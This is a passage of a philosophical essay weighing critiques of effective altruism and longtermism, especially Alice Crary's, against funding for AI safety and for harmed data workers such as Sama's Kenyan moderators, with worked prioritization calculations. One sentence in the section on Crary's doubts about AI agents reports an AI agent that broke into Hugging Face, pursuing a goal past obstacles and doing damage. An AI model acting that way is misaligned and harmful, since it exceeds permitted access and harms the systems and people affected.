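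The history of the leading AI companies gives Crary's argument some support. Her talk *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's founders promised in 2015 to build artificial general intelligence for all humanity. Dario Amodei and others then founded Anthropic in search of a better approach, and in 2023 Elon Musk founded xAI "to build a good AGI". Each group presented itself as a more responsible builder and added a competitor. Commercial rivalry would probably have started a race anyway, but worry about safety seems to have led some of the strongest competitors to enter it.

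In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres (2024) add a charge about origins, arguing that the values behind the drive for artificial general intelligence come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as aging, and several of the other movements share that hope. Gebru and Torres hold that the racism, ableism and other prejudices of the eugenic tradition remain widespread in the movement to build artificial general intelligence, and that this movement builds systems that harm marginalized groups while talk of "safety" helps it evade accountability. They want researchers to work on well-defined tasks for which people can develop safety protocols.

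Part of their evidence is that the same people are involved in several of these movements. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres cites Nick Bostrom, a founder of longtermism whose institute shared offices for years with the main effective altruist organization. The two adopted an acronym because tracing such links name by name through a whole paper was unmanageable.

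Ideas probably traveled between these groups because they shared offices, but their members can still reject each other's conclusions. Crary's talk describes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was on an early transhumanist email list with Bostrom, urging the United States to halt AI research and destroy rogue data centers from the air. Others in the industry who share the hope of a technological utopia want to build AI as fast as possible. The same label fits both camps, so it doesn't help much in predicting how a person will treat AI companies. A person can also fear an AI catastrophe because it would kill eight billion living people, and that concern doesn't depend on any premise from eugenics.

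*The toxic ideology of longtermism* (Crary, 2023) gives a better example of prejudice. In his 2013 doctoral thesis, the longtermist Nick Beckstead argued that saving lives in rich countries is substantially more important for humanity's future because people there are generally more innovative and productive. He later added a note denying that these lives are intrinsically more valuable and saying that public health should generally favor worse-off countries. Crary replies that he has not disavowed the reasoning. This criticism is stronger than one based on longtermism's intellectual ancestry, because it shows that if people value a life partly by its effects on the distant future, a data labeler in Nairobi could count for less than the engineer who uses the labels.

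### Crary on the "point of view of the universe"

Crary's 2023 article makes the most developed epistemic charge. Her target is the assumption that we can recognize and compare well-being from a detached "point of view of the universe", a phrase from the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Longtermists judge actions by their effects on well-being, which they measure from no particular person's perspective.
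2. Structural injustice lies in how social arrangements hold some groups down, and nobody can understand it without knowing the history and function of those arrangements.
3. The detached perspective leaves that history out.
4. So longtermists can't recognize structural injustice or judge the movements that fight it.
5. Unjust arrangements survive partly by obscuring the suffering they cause, so a method that overlooks this suffering helps them survive.

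Data work illustrates the second and third steps. A scoring rubric can record the healthy years that moderators lose, but it has no entry for the confidentiality agreements that kept them from describing their work, or for Sama's dismissal of the man who led their attempt to unionize. These omitted facts help explain why the harm continued for years and why a court case might achieve more than a therapy fund.

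Crary's main example is climate change. She complains that William MacAskill's and Toby Ord's books on longtermism consider only remedies that leave the economic system alone, such as clean energy, geoengineering and international agreements to cut emissions. They also treat climate change as less urgent than AI because it is less likely to kill everyone, though it is already killing people and driving them from their homes. MacAskill does write that warming could do a "colossal injustice" to poor farming countries, but Crary objects that he sets aside the question of how to respond. The books are good evidence of what two leading longtermists chose to emphasize, but weaker evidence that their method forced that choice, since other people could use it and recommend radical reform.

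Crary's complaint about abstraction resembles one made by the conservative philosopher Michael Oakeshott. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Oakeshott thought that ideologies simplify practical experience and become harmful when they bring into politics a way of thinking from elsewhere, such as industry. Crary similarly objects to treating charity as strategic investment. But Oakeshott was just as suspicious of grand plans to remake society, so the resemblance should make Crary's readers cautious about radical alternatives too.

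### Crary on cover for AI companies

In her 2026 talk, Crary turns from what longtermists overlook to who benefits from longtermism. She argues that it presents artificial general intelligence as humanity's most important philanthropic project and encourages people to play down the damage companies do while pursuing it. As an example of this attitude, she quotes Musk saying of his businesses, "They are philanthropy."

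Crary also argues that longtermism came before effective altruism. In the usual history, Peter Singer's argument about poverty inspired effective altruism, and some effective altruists later turned to the long-term future. Crary points out that Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and argued in a 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste", that protecting humanity's expansion into space should be our top moral priority. Ord was already working with Bostrom by 2006, and Yudkowsky used the phrase "effective altruism" in 2007, four years before the movement took that name. MacAskill's and Ord's books on longtermism never mention transhumanism, she says, so their readers got an incomplete picture of where the ideas came from.

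Her evidence about money is more substantial. The Future of Life Institute, which she describes as longtermist, received $14 million from Musk and $650 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In her 2023 article, she adds that a fund run by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which MacAskill advised, committed $14 million to his main organization and $15 million to another that he advised. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Crary thinks longtermism attracts such donors because it involves no scrutiny of how they got rich and encourages them to see themselves as saviors of the world. She accepts that many longtermists are sincere, which is consistent with a charge about longtermism's function.

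Her explanation is less convincing because longtermists have also made proposals that didn't suit their donors. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems, which would have cost the leading companies a great deal. Yet Musk signed the letter and founded xAI in the same year, so believing in the danger didn't stop him from building AI. Longtermist arguments can go against AI companies' interests and still make the companies' owners look thoughtful.

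### What origins and funding can show

In *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, Chappell (2023) dismisses objections based on who likes an idea. Musk's enthusiasm for longtermism doesn't make it false, just as Hitler's vegetarianism gives us no reason to torture animals. The same applies to Bostrom's email lists. The strength of an argument that AI could kill everyone depends on its premises about AI, not on who first thought of it or who funded the work.

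Origins and funding matter more when readers have to trust somebody's judgment. If a drug company pays for a trial of its own drug, the drug may still work, but doctors have good reason to check the data. Rankings of the world's problems rely on many judgments that nobody can check directly, such as the amount by which further research would reduce the risk from AI. Donors also influence who is paid to make those judgments. A field could lean toward its donors' views even if every researcher in it were honest, because people with other views found work elsewhere.

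The sensible response is to redo the calculation with different inputs. In the earlier worked example, counting only people alive today cut AI's lead in scale from 100,000 times to 8,000 times. A bias in the decision to count future people could therefore change the size of AI's lead a lot without being enough to produce the ranking. Bias is more worrying in estimates of how much good another research grant would do, because nobody outside the field can easily check them.

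Chappell also questions the critics' motives. He notes that well-paid academics have reasons to prefer moral views that value saying the right things over giving money away, and that some critics complain of losing funding to causes that effective altruists prefer. He uses these motives to explain why people would attack effective altruism even if it were right. His explanation may be partly correct, but it doesn't refute Crary's arguments, just as Bostrom's email lists don't refute longtermism.

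### Whether effective altruists can support institutional change

A related complaint, the institutional critique, is that effective altruists treat the symptoms of injustice and neglect the laws and economic systems that cause it. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan gave an early version in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), where she asked how anyone could calculate the expected value of becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary. The critics would predict that effective altruists will pay for data workers' therapy and ignore labor law.

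Berkey (2017) answers in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* that no plausible version of the complaint conflicts with the movement's core commitments. If the evidence showed that political reform did the most good, effective altruists should spend most of their time and money on it. They already support work on existential risk, which has a low chance of success but an enormous potential benefit, so they can't reject reform just because it is unlikely to succeed.

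Berkey, in *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism*, reduces effective altruism to three commitments: people's needs and interests give us strong reasons to help them, everyone's needs matter equally wherever they live, and we should use the best available evidence. Someone can accept all three and also believe in workers' rights. But effective altruists' moral views are less varied than these principles allow. In an older survey that Berkey cites, 56% of effective altruists called themselves utilitarians, another 13% favored other theories that judge actions by their consequences, and only 8% chose theories based on duties or virtues. If most of the people who make the rankings think this way, they may give justice little attention even though the principles don't exclude it.

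Berkey also points out that institutional reform is slow and often helps different people from those who are suffering now. A critic who prefers reform to malaria nets gives up a near-certain benefit to today's poor for an uncertain benefit to people in the future. That resembles the trade critics condemn when longtermists make it. A new Kenyan law on outsourcing might protect future labelers, but it wouldn't treat the people Perrigo interviewed.

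In *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, Freiman (2025) defends individual donors with a variation on Singer's pond. Hundreds of children are drowning in a huge lake, and the town has organized volunteers to fence it off. One more builder won't decide whether the fence gets finished, while one more lifeguard will save several children. Freiman concludes that the extra volunteer should be a lifeguard, even though the fence would do more good than any lifeguard could. For the same reason, a donor shouldn't leave people to die in order to join a revolution that will succeed or fail without her.

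This argument works against joining a vast movement, but data workers' advocates don't have one. If the whole field spends a few million dollars a year, a $400,000 grant for lawyers would add substantially to its work. Freiman accepts that supporting institutional change is sometimes the best thing an individual can do, and funding a small union or a test case in court could qualify. This fits the advice in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* (Broi 2019) that critics should attack the movement's working assumptions, such as diminishing returns, instead of its core principles.

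Crary thinks these replies don't address the objection. In *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (Crary, 2021), she considers the proposal that effective altruists could use methods from history and political theory to evaluate social movements. She objects that they would still be asking which action has the best measurable effects. Political movements try to change the norms people live by, and she thinks it is confused to assess such a change the way one assesses a drug.

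She bases this on a different view of morality, taken partly from Philippa Foot, Iris Murdoch and Elizabeth Anscombe, philosophers who studied at Oxford around the time of the Second World War. On this view, values are part of the social world, and we need a trained sensitivity to see them. The right action sometimes aims at people's welfare and sometimes at giving them what they are owed. In the second case, we shouldn't call the result morally worse because it produced less welfare. If this is correct, "the most good" is not a single quantity that a donor can maximize.

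Chappell argues that if the evidence suggests that trying to change the system is a better bet than the alternatives, effective altruists should try it, and that otherwise critics have no basis for recommending it. He also asks why the harms of racism should be impossible to estimate if people can make rough estimates of the harm of human extinction.

Crary can escape the dilemma when someone is owed a debt. An AI company should pay for its moderators' treatment whether or not that is the best way to improve the world, so she can defend the payment without a favorable estimate. The dilemma is much harder to escape for a donor who owes nobody in particular. Such a donor can't fund every just cause, and a trained sensitivity to injustice doesn't remove the need to choose between, for example, a union in Nairobi and a campaign against child labor in cobalt mines.

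Crary's argument is weak where it infers limits on what we can compare from the kind of knowledge we need. She is right that nobody can understand data work from health statistics alone. But a grantmaker could read what workers wrote for the Data Workers' Inquiry, learn why they fear speaking out, and then judge that a legal fund would help them more than a counseling service. The historical knowledge improves that comparison.

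### Stated values and hidden ones

80,000 Hours says that it takes a longtermist perspective and describes the figures in its rubric as judgment calls. It thereby concedes that its ranking is not neutral, since people who care more about present suffering or about who caused a harm would rank problems differently. But this openness makes it harder to accuse 80,000 Hours of hiding its assumptions, because readers can see them, reject them and change the scores.

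Openness about values doesn't remove every distortion, though. Many people will see only a list of "the world's most pressing problems" and never reach the explanation of whose values produced it. The organization can disclose only the choices it knows it is making, so someone who has never heard of gag agreements won't warn readers that the rubric leaves them out. The epistemic charge is strongest when it claims only that readers and authors miss the same injustices without anyone hiding them.

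The critics' priorities aren't neutral either. Buchanan and Levinson ask how critics living in an ideological society can know that ideology hasn't distorted their criticism too. One common answer is that critics use the same kinds of reasoning as everyone else, only more consistently and with better facts. But ideology may distort that ordinary reasoning too, for instance by leading people to give women's testimony less weight.

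Crary thinks every useful view of society comes from a particular standpoint and should be shaped by the experience of marginalized people, so she would not be troubled by the remark that her own perspective is partial. But her position does not settle which marginalized people to put first. Injured moderators want compensation, while young people looking for work in Nairobi want outsourcing firms to keep hiring. A mother whose child has malaria might prefer that donors ignore both. Each knows something about injustice that a spreadsheet omits, so a decision to put moderators first also needs a justification.

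Crary's objection to unaccountable philanthropy also applies to the funding of causes she favors. She cites work that revives an older debate about the political influence of the Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie foundations. The Ford Foundation now pays for legal work on behalf of tech workers, and the MacArthur Foundation supports Gebru's institute. These grants may be excellent, but voters had no more say in them than in Musk's.

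*The insidious ambiguity of ideology* holds that not all thinking is ideological, even if everyone is partial. It treats ideology as a bad way of thinking that anyone can fall into at times, so the accusation still has meaning. On this approach, we should judge whether people are thinking ideologically by how they handle evidence. A longtermist who never asks who made the training data would be thinking ideologically, and so would a critic who refused to consider evidence that AI was becoming more dangerous. Buchanan and Levinson find a hopeful example in the first British campaigners against slavery, who saw through the racism of their own society. They add that such pioneers have often been privileged people who could risk offending others, so working at Oxford or earning a professor's salary doesn't disqualify anyone from seeing through an ideology.

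### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

A functional charge is a claim about effects, so evidence can test it. Molly White makes this charge in *Effective obfuscation*, arguing that once people believe AI might soon destroy the world or cure every disease, it is easy to distract them from "ghost labor", biased algorithms and artists' rights. This distraction could reduce public concern, cut funding for research on present harms, or lead companies to behave worse, and the evidence differs for each effect.

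The best evidence about distraction is on public concern. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by the University of Zurich political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms, which was much greater throughout. Friedrich's smaller experiment, described earlier, also found no sign of distraction.

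These results are strong evidence against the idea that each new worry pushes out an old one. But participants read only a few headlines, which differs from following the news for years, and they could say they were concerned about everything without giving anything up. A minister with time for one AI bill, or an editor with space for one story, has to choose. People who worry about biased algorithms may also have given no thought to the people who label the data.

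On the budget figures given earlier, donors spend hundreds of times as much on AI safety as on data workers, but the figures don't show whether safety took money from data workers. Coefficient Giving grew out of effective altruism, and without its interest in AI it might well have spent its AI money on malaria or farm animals. Other foundations made new grants for topics that include workers' rights during the same boom in safety funding, and nobody knows what they would have given without the boom.

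Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics work largely apart. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences on machine learning and language technology between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field, and about 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. This division could leave many safety researchers unaware of how companies obtain their labels. But it doesn't show whether safety research weakened AI ethics, because both fields can grow without much collaboration between them.

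The Kenyan cases suggest that longtermism doesn't explain the companies' conduct. Sama's dispute with its moderators began in 2019, before most people had heard of longtermism. Meta claimed that it never employed the moderators, and Sama appealed to local wages. Companies that outsource unpleasant work usually defend themselves in these ways, and neither defense depends on a theory about the far future. OpenAI is a better case for the critics because it presented its project as serving all humanity, but it too defended itself simply by pointing to its contractor.

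Longtermism could still help companies by influencing lawmakers. Crary says people worried about existential risk often try to block regulation aimed at other harms. Her evidence in the talk is a remark that racial justice and related issues are less "existentially serious" than a takeover by machines. That remark ranks the problems but doesn't oppose any regulation. Records of lobbying and of which bills passed would be better evidence.

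Chappell argues that attacks on effective altruism give "moral cover" to people who would rather not donate. He calculates that talking one person out of giving $50,000 a year to the best charities would lead to about ten more deaths a year. The calculation is reasonable, but he doesn't show that Crary or anyone else has talked people out of giving. Each side accuses the other of excusing complacency, but neither has measured this effect.

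### Crary's doubts about AI agents

One of Crary's 2026 arguments is factual. She doubts that language models will become "agentic", because she thinks agency requires the ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether one should act on it. Without agency, she argues, models won't improve themselves and set off explosive technological growth. She calls the belief that agency will simply emerge from complex systems "more religious than scientific".

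Recent progress has made this argument very hard to defend. In November 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported that the length of the largely software tasks models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need, and counts a length as within reach if the model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the limit was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization.

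Crary could reply that a model can work for a day without reflecting on its reasons as a person does. She may be right, but a model can be dangerous without such reflection. The agent that broke into Hugging Face pursued a goal through several obstacles and did damage along the way. Models that can do skilled programming can also help build better models, which is the kind of self-improvement she thought would need agency in her stronger sense.

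Her other arguments, including the one about history and injustice, don't depend on this forecast. Private money can distort public debate whether or not the donors are right about AI. If anything, faster progress makes that worry more urgent, since the same people may come to control far more powerful systems. She also objects to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being, because it implies that an enormous population with barely tolerable lives would be better than a smaller one that flourishes. But that objection applies only to some longtermists. Chappell, for example, defends a moderate longtermism that gives extra weight to people who already exist.

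Crary can no longer treat the catastrophe as a fantasy that companies use to excuse themselves. She says there is "no excuse" for overlooking the harms of building large language models, and that is still true of the companies that cause them. But a donor who knows about the moderators and funds work on dangerous agents instead isn't overlooking those harms, so Crary would need to show that the donor has chosen wrongly.

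## Building justice into prioritization

A donor who accepts some of these objections could give extra weight to people who are badly off, fulfill any duties of justice before ranking causes, compare the strength of people's claims, or split her money among causes favored by different moral outlooks. Each change addresses part of the criticism, but none reliably ranks data workers ahead of AI safety.

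### Extra weight for the worse off

Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Instead of adding up people's well-being directly, they apply a function f to each person's well-being and add up the results:

total value = f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ)

The function f is increasing, so more well-being is always better, and concave, so each extra point adds less than the one before. Suppose f is the square root. Raising a worker's well-being from 25 to 36 then adds 1 to the total, but raising a better-off person's from 100 to 111 adds only about 0.5.

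Economists use a similar weight for money, because an extra dollar usually helps a poor person more than a rich one:

weight = (reference income / person's income)^η

The exponent η (eta) controls how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. When η is 1, a 10% raise does the same amount of good at every income. Sama's entry-level pay of $301 a month comes to $3,612 a year. Compared with an extra dollar for someone at the reference income of $80,000, an extra dollar for a Sama worker counts about 22 times as much at η = 1 and about 490 times as much at η = 2.

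AI risk originally scored 1,000 times as high as data work. The table shows how that lead changes when we multiply the value of helping data workers by the weight.

| | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight for a Sama worker | 22 | 490 |
| AI's lead if only data workers get the weight | 45 times | 2 times |
| AI's lead if half the victims of a catastrophe get it too | 520 times | 500 times |

An AI catastrophe would kill poor people as well as rich ones, so anyone who gives extra weight to poor workers must also give it to poor victims. If half the victims were as poor as Sama's staff, AI's lead couldn't fall below a factor of 500, however large η became. On current budgets, AI's lead may be only a factor of 10, and the same weights would reduce it to about 5.

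A prioritarian could choose a more sharply curved f. If f is the square root and a worker has a quarter of someone else's well-being, a small gain for the worker counts twice as much as the same gain for the other person. For it to count 1,000 times as much, the value of an extra point would have to fall with roughly the fifth power of well-being. Few people give the worse off that much priority. A sharply curved f also gives great weight to early deaths, because a child who dies in a catastrophe has had very little well-being over her life.

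The table gives too much weight to data workers' harms because it applies income weights, which are meant for money, to their trauma as well as their lost pay. The 80,000 Hours rubric already counts a healthy year the same for rich and poor people, so only the lost pay needs a correction for the workers' poverty.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a 2026 call for new funds in global health and well-being, shows how a large funder uses these weights. It values preventing the loss of one healthy year at $100,000 and sets a goal of about $1,000 in benefits per dollar. It treats the value of income as logarithmic, which means η = 1. Its figures imply a reference income of about $50,000, so a dollar for a Sama worker has a weight of about 14.

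By this standard, a donor who doubled the pay of the 1,108 people Sama laid off would produce about $10 of benefits per dollar, a hundredth of what Coefficient Giving wants. But if a $400,000 grant paid for a lawsuit that forced companies to double those workers' pay for ten years, it would produce about $960 per dollar, or somewhat less after subtracting the cost to shareholders. If the lawsuit had a one-in-ten chance of winning, the expected benefit would fall to $96 per dollar. Income weights therefore give donors a much better reason to fund a promising legal campaign than to supplement wages directly.

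However, the weights don't account for who caused a harm. A moderator whose employer caused her trauma gets the same weight as an equally poor neighbor with malaria, and a much higher weight than an American moderator with the same trauma.

### Paying debts before ranking causes

Another approach is to meet duties of justice first and rank causes only for the money that remains. Effective altruism's central recommendation, as Crisp and Pummer (2020) describe it in *Effective Justice*, already allows this. They say effective altruists should do the most good they can with their charitable resources without violating side constraints, which are moral limits on how a person may pursue even a good goal.

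Suppose an AI company sets aside $100 million for good causes and owes its moderators $5 million in medical care. It should pay the $5 million even if AI safety does a thousand times more good per dollar, and use its ranking of causes to spend the other $95 million. The ranking doesn't change, so AI safety may get all of the $95 million.

An uninvolved donor has no such debt, so she allocates her full $100 million by ranking causes, and data workers may get none of it. The limit therefore suits companies better than donors. Crisp and Pummer similarly suggest that we may have a strict duty not to steal purses but no equally strict duty to stop others from stealing them.

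Some donors fall between these two cases. Coefficient Giving's largest funding partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook but left long before Sama hired moderators for it, so he wasn't an executive when they fell ill. But if he held shares at the time, he received part of anything Meta wrongly saved on their care. Coefficient Giving's *The AI Windfall* reports that people who recently got rich from AI have given tens of millions of dollars this year to help factory-farmed animals. Donors like these may owe something to data workers before they choose a cause, though a small shareholder might owe very little.

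This approach is hardest to apply when duties conflict. An AI company has a duty not to injure its moderators and a duty not to release a system that might kill people. Safety work on its own models is therefore a duty rather than charity, and it doesn't have to wait until the moderators have counseling. Meta can afford both, but a company that can't may have to stop building the system.

Sama's liquidation is a more realistic conflict, since the company may not be able to pay all its creditors. Crisp and Pummer imagine someone who must break either moderately serious promises to two people or very serious promises to ten. They think we should commit the smaller injustice, though they acknowledge that certain Stoic arguments would imply that both options are wrong and neither has priority. The Stoic answer does not help a liquidator, who has to pay someone. But choosing the smaller injustice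 means comparing debts by their size and number, so applying the limit requires a kind of ranking, even though the limit was supposed to come before any ranking.

Someone also has to decide how large the debt is, and a company that estimates its own debt has a reason to choose a low figure. A court or a union would be a better judge, which is one reason the Kenyan lawsuits matter even to people who think AI safety deserves most charitable money.

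### Strength-weighted claims per dollar

Rethink Priorities suggests that contractualists who want to maximize something should maximize "the relevant strength-weighted moral claims that are addressed per dollar spent". To score a project, we measure claims as in the earlier comparison of counseling and AI safety, add up the relevant claims the project addresses, and divide by its cost.

Contractualists usually refuse to combine different people's claims, so they need a reason to combine them here. Rethink Priorities offers one using the case of Nora, who will die unless we save her instead of a group of people facing permanent paraplegia. If only one person faces paraplegia, we should save Nora. If a second person does too, we should give the group at least a slightly better chance of being saved, or we'd be acting as if the second person weren't there. Once the group is large enough, we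 should save it instead of Nora. If its members faced only papercuts, we should save Nora however many of them there were.

The table applies this method to $1,000, using the assumptions from earlier sections. The money can buy counseling for one worker, 167 malaria nets, or AI safety work that cuts everyone's risk of death by one in a billion.

| | Counseling | Malaria nets | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
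| People helped | 1 | 167 | 8 billion |
| Strength of each claim | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.00000002 |
| Total if every claim counts | 0.4 | 6.7 | **160** |
| Total if claims below a hundredth of the worker's don't count | 0.4 | **6.7** | 0 |
| Total if claims below half of the worker's don't count | **0.4** | 0 | 0 |

Each cutoff ranks a different cause first. Data workers come first only if we ignore claims a tenth as strong as theirs, but those claims belong to people whose children may die of malaria. It would be hard to explain to 167 of them that their risk of death was too small to consider next to one person's trauma. A more moderate cutoff excludes AI safety but puts the nets first. Defenders of this method would need a principled reason for their cutoff, and there is no agreed one.

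We could also give more weight to the claims of people who have been wronged. For counseling to beat nets at the moderate cutoff, the wrong would have to make the worker's claim about 17 times as strong. That may be reasonable when the company that wronged her is spending the money, but it is much harder to justify for an uninvolved donor. Similarly, Rethink Priorities grants that sharing a country might strengthen someone's claim on us, but doubts that this justifies helping homeless people at home before far worse-off people abroad.

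### Separate budgets for moral outlooks

All these methods produce a single ranking in the end. A funder can avoid that by giving each moral outlook its own budget. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* sets out the foundation's current version of this policy, which draws on an article from 2016. It now divides its money between four worldviews:

- global health and well-being, which favors measurable gains, often for some of the world's poorest people;
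- global catastrophic risk, which aims to prevent unlikely disasters that could do extraordinary harm;
- scientific and technological progress;
- an "animal-inclusive" worldview, which extends concern to other species.

Coefficient Giving keeps its policy despite presenting a good argument against it. An investor who knew which stock would do best would put all her money in it, and a philanthropist can take bigger risks than an investor because philanthropy has no equivalent of bankruptcy. But the foundation thinks its uncertainty is much deeper than an investor's. Someone who thinks animal suffering matters even a little may rank work on factory farming far above global health, while someone who thinks it doesn't matter will consider the same work worthless. More data won't settle the disagreement, and there may be no neutral scale for comparing the two views.

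Coefficient Giving decides how much money each worldview gets mainly by how credible the worldview seems, and accepts that this won't maximize impact by any single standard. It says dividing the money can make sense even if worldviews could be compared on a common scale, because the best opportunities within each one run out. It also says smaller donors may reasonably stick to one area.

If each worldview had its own budget, nobody would compare work across worldviews, so a thousandfold gap between AI and data work would no longer matter if the two belonged to different ones. But none of the four worldviews is based on justice, and there is no sign of a budget for data workers.

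Coefficient Giving's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* is a call for proposals worth $10 million to $30 million. It mentions content moderation once, in an example of a project that would track AI's effects on jobs, hours and income in poorer countries. The example treats moderators as people whose jobs AI may take and doesn't mention the harm they suffered while helping to make it. Another example, a grant to help regulators in poorer countries oversee gig platforms, could benefit people who label data online. Coefficient Giving plans to judge applications, including any to protect data workers, by the usual criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability.

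The foundation's 2026 call for new global health funds is an even worse fit. The foundation is seeking funds that could eventually spend $100 million or more, and it expects $100 million to save a million healthy years. In the worked example, all the world's data workers together lose 100,000 healthy years annually, so a fund that size would have to undo ten years of the entire harm.

Some of the foundation's money has paid for data work. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it recommended two contracts worth $126,250 with Surge AI, a data-labeling company, to help a researcher produce data for AI safety experiments. This was an ordinary purchase, and nothing suggests anyone was mistreated. But it makes the foundation a client of the industry, and so gives it a duty to check how the industry treats its workers.

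Criminal justice reform shows what can happen to a justice-based cause when a funder doesn't treat justice as a worldview with its own budget. Robinson and Berger (2021), in *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization*, report that Open Philanthropy made hundreds of grants in this area, worth more than $130 million over six years, before turning the program into a separate organization, Just Impact. Sempere (2022), in *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy’s Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*, notes that Open Philanthropy gave Just Impact $50 million to start with, and explained that its own global health work was significantly more cost-effective. If justice had had a separate budget, this comparison wouldn't have counted against the program.

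Even a small justice budget could help data workers. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). One percent of that is $10 million, several times what donors seem to spend on data workers now. But data workers would have to share it with prisoners, child miners and everyone else who suffers injustice. The foundation also reports that it still faces some "zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds", so the new budget would probably take money from existing ones.

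The people who run a foundation also decide which outlooks are credible enough to deserve a budget, so this method can reproduce the blind spots that Crary complains about. *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays the writer Jack Lewars's related worry that a single mistake can spread through the whole system when one funder with one mindset controls most of the money. The post was responding to Coefficient Giving's commitment of $1 billion to charities recommended by GiveWell, described in *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026). Many independent funders protect against this risk better than many budgets inside one foundation. The German development agency GIZ, for example, has published research on data workers without having to persuade Coefficient Giving that they matter.

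### Effective Justice

Crisp and Pummer propose a movement called Effective Justice, which would seek the most justice per unit of effort, much as effective altruism seeks the most benefit. It holds that we all have a reason to promote justice for everyone, whatever their race, gender or relationship to us. It also holds that, other things being equal, we have more reason to promote more justice, and most reason to promote as much as possible.

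They describe four ways to promote justice: committing fewer injustices ourselves, preventing other people's unjust acts, improving unjust institutions, and distributing benefits more fairly. An AI company could start paying for counseling. A donor could fund a lawsuit against the company, lobby for a better labor law in Kenya, or give money to people who are much worse off than others through no fault of their own.

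In one of Crisp and Pummer's examples, a donor has $60,000 to spend on justice in education. She could pay tuition at an elite university for a relatively poor American student, or help Oxfam build several schools for hundreds of girls in poorer countries. Crisp and Pummer think she has more reason to support the schools, as far as justice is concerned. They also argue that correcting an injustice of a given size matters just as much however many others we have already corrected, whereas one more species may matter less if the world already has 10,000.

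Effective Justice answers Gabriel's complaint that effective altruists give justice no independent weight. Under this approach, ending gag agreements for moderators would count in favor of a lawsuit even if nobody's health improved. The approach can also take past wrongs into account, since compensating people for them is one way to promote justice.

Effective Justice may not favor data workers. If we care most about unjust distributions, many people are much worse off than Sama's staff, who earned about 2.5 times the minimum wage. If we care most about companies' unjust acts, a lawsuit over hidden dangers ranks much higher. Crisp and Pummer concede that these may be different kinds of justice with no common scale. Outsourcing can increase one kind by raising incomes in poor neighborhoods and reduce another by exposing workers to trauma. Effective Justice might then have to become several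 movements, each with its own ranking.

According to Crisp and Pummer, the philosophers Jeff McMahan, T. M. Scanlon and Johann Frick have all argued that our only reason to prevent someone else's wrongdoing is to prevent its bad effects. On that view, a donor has no more reason to prevent trauma caused by a negligent employer than equally bad trauma caused by an accident. Crisp and Pummer reply that if justice gives us a reason to avoid acting unjustly ourselves, it isn't clear why it would give us no reason to prevent others from doing so. Their reply is plausible, but even if it is right, the extra reason could be too weak to change many rankings.

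Another objection is that we should honor justice instead of promoting it. Suppose an executive withholds counseling at one site to pay for a campaign that wins counseling for workers at ten others. This might increase justice overall, but the workers at the first site could still say that the executive had wronged them. Crisp and Pummer can agree, because they allow that we may have stricter duties to avoid committing injustice than to prevent it. A company that accepted Effective Justice could therefore still have to meet its own obligations before promoting justice elsewhere.

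The problem of adding up harms also applies to injustices. Suppose an AI company wrongs 100 million people slightly by using their posts without permission, and wrongs one moderator gravely. If small injustices add up without limit, enough misused posts will outweigh her trauma, as enough annoyed users did under full aggregation. A defender could say that trivial injustices don't count against grave ones, but would then need a cutoff, as Rethink Priorities does.

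Crary would probably reject Effective Justice altogether. She objects to treating a change in social norms as a quantity to measure and compare, and Effective Justice still measures and compares, using units of justice instead of units of well-being. Crisp and Pummer don't favor donations over politics. They call Effective Justice "means neutral" and expect some of its followers to choose political action. This answers the complaint that effective altruists ignore institutions, but not Crary's objection to maximizing.

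Critics who accept such comparisons could also put AI safety first, even in a ranking based entirely on justice, if the risk is high enough and donors can reduce it. Building a system that might kill eight billion people without their consent is plausibly one of the gravest injustices a company could commit. Crisp and Pummer expect the two movements to overlap less if effective altruists put existential risk first, depending partly on whether justice covers future people. But everyone alive today already has a claim of justice not to be killed.
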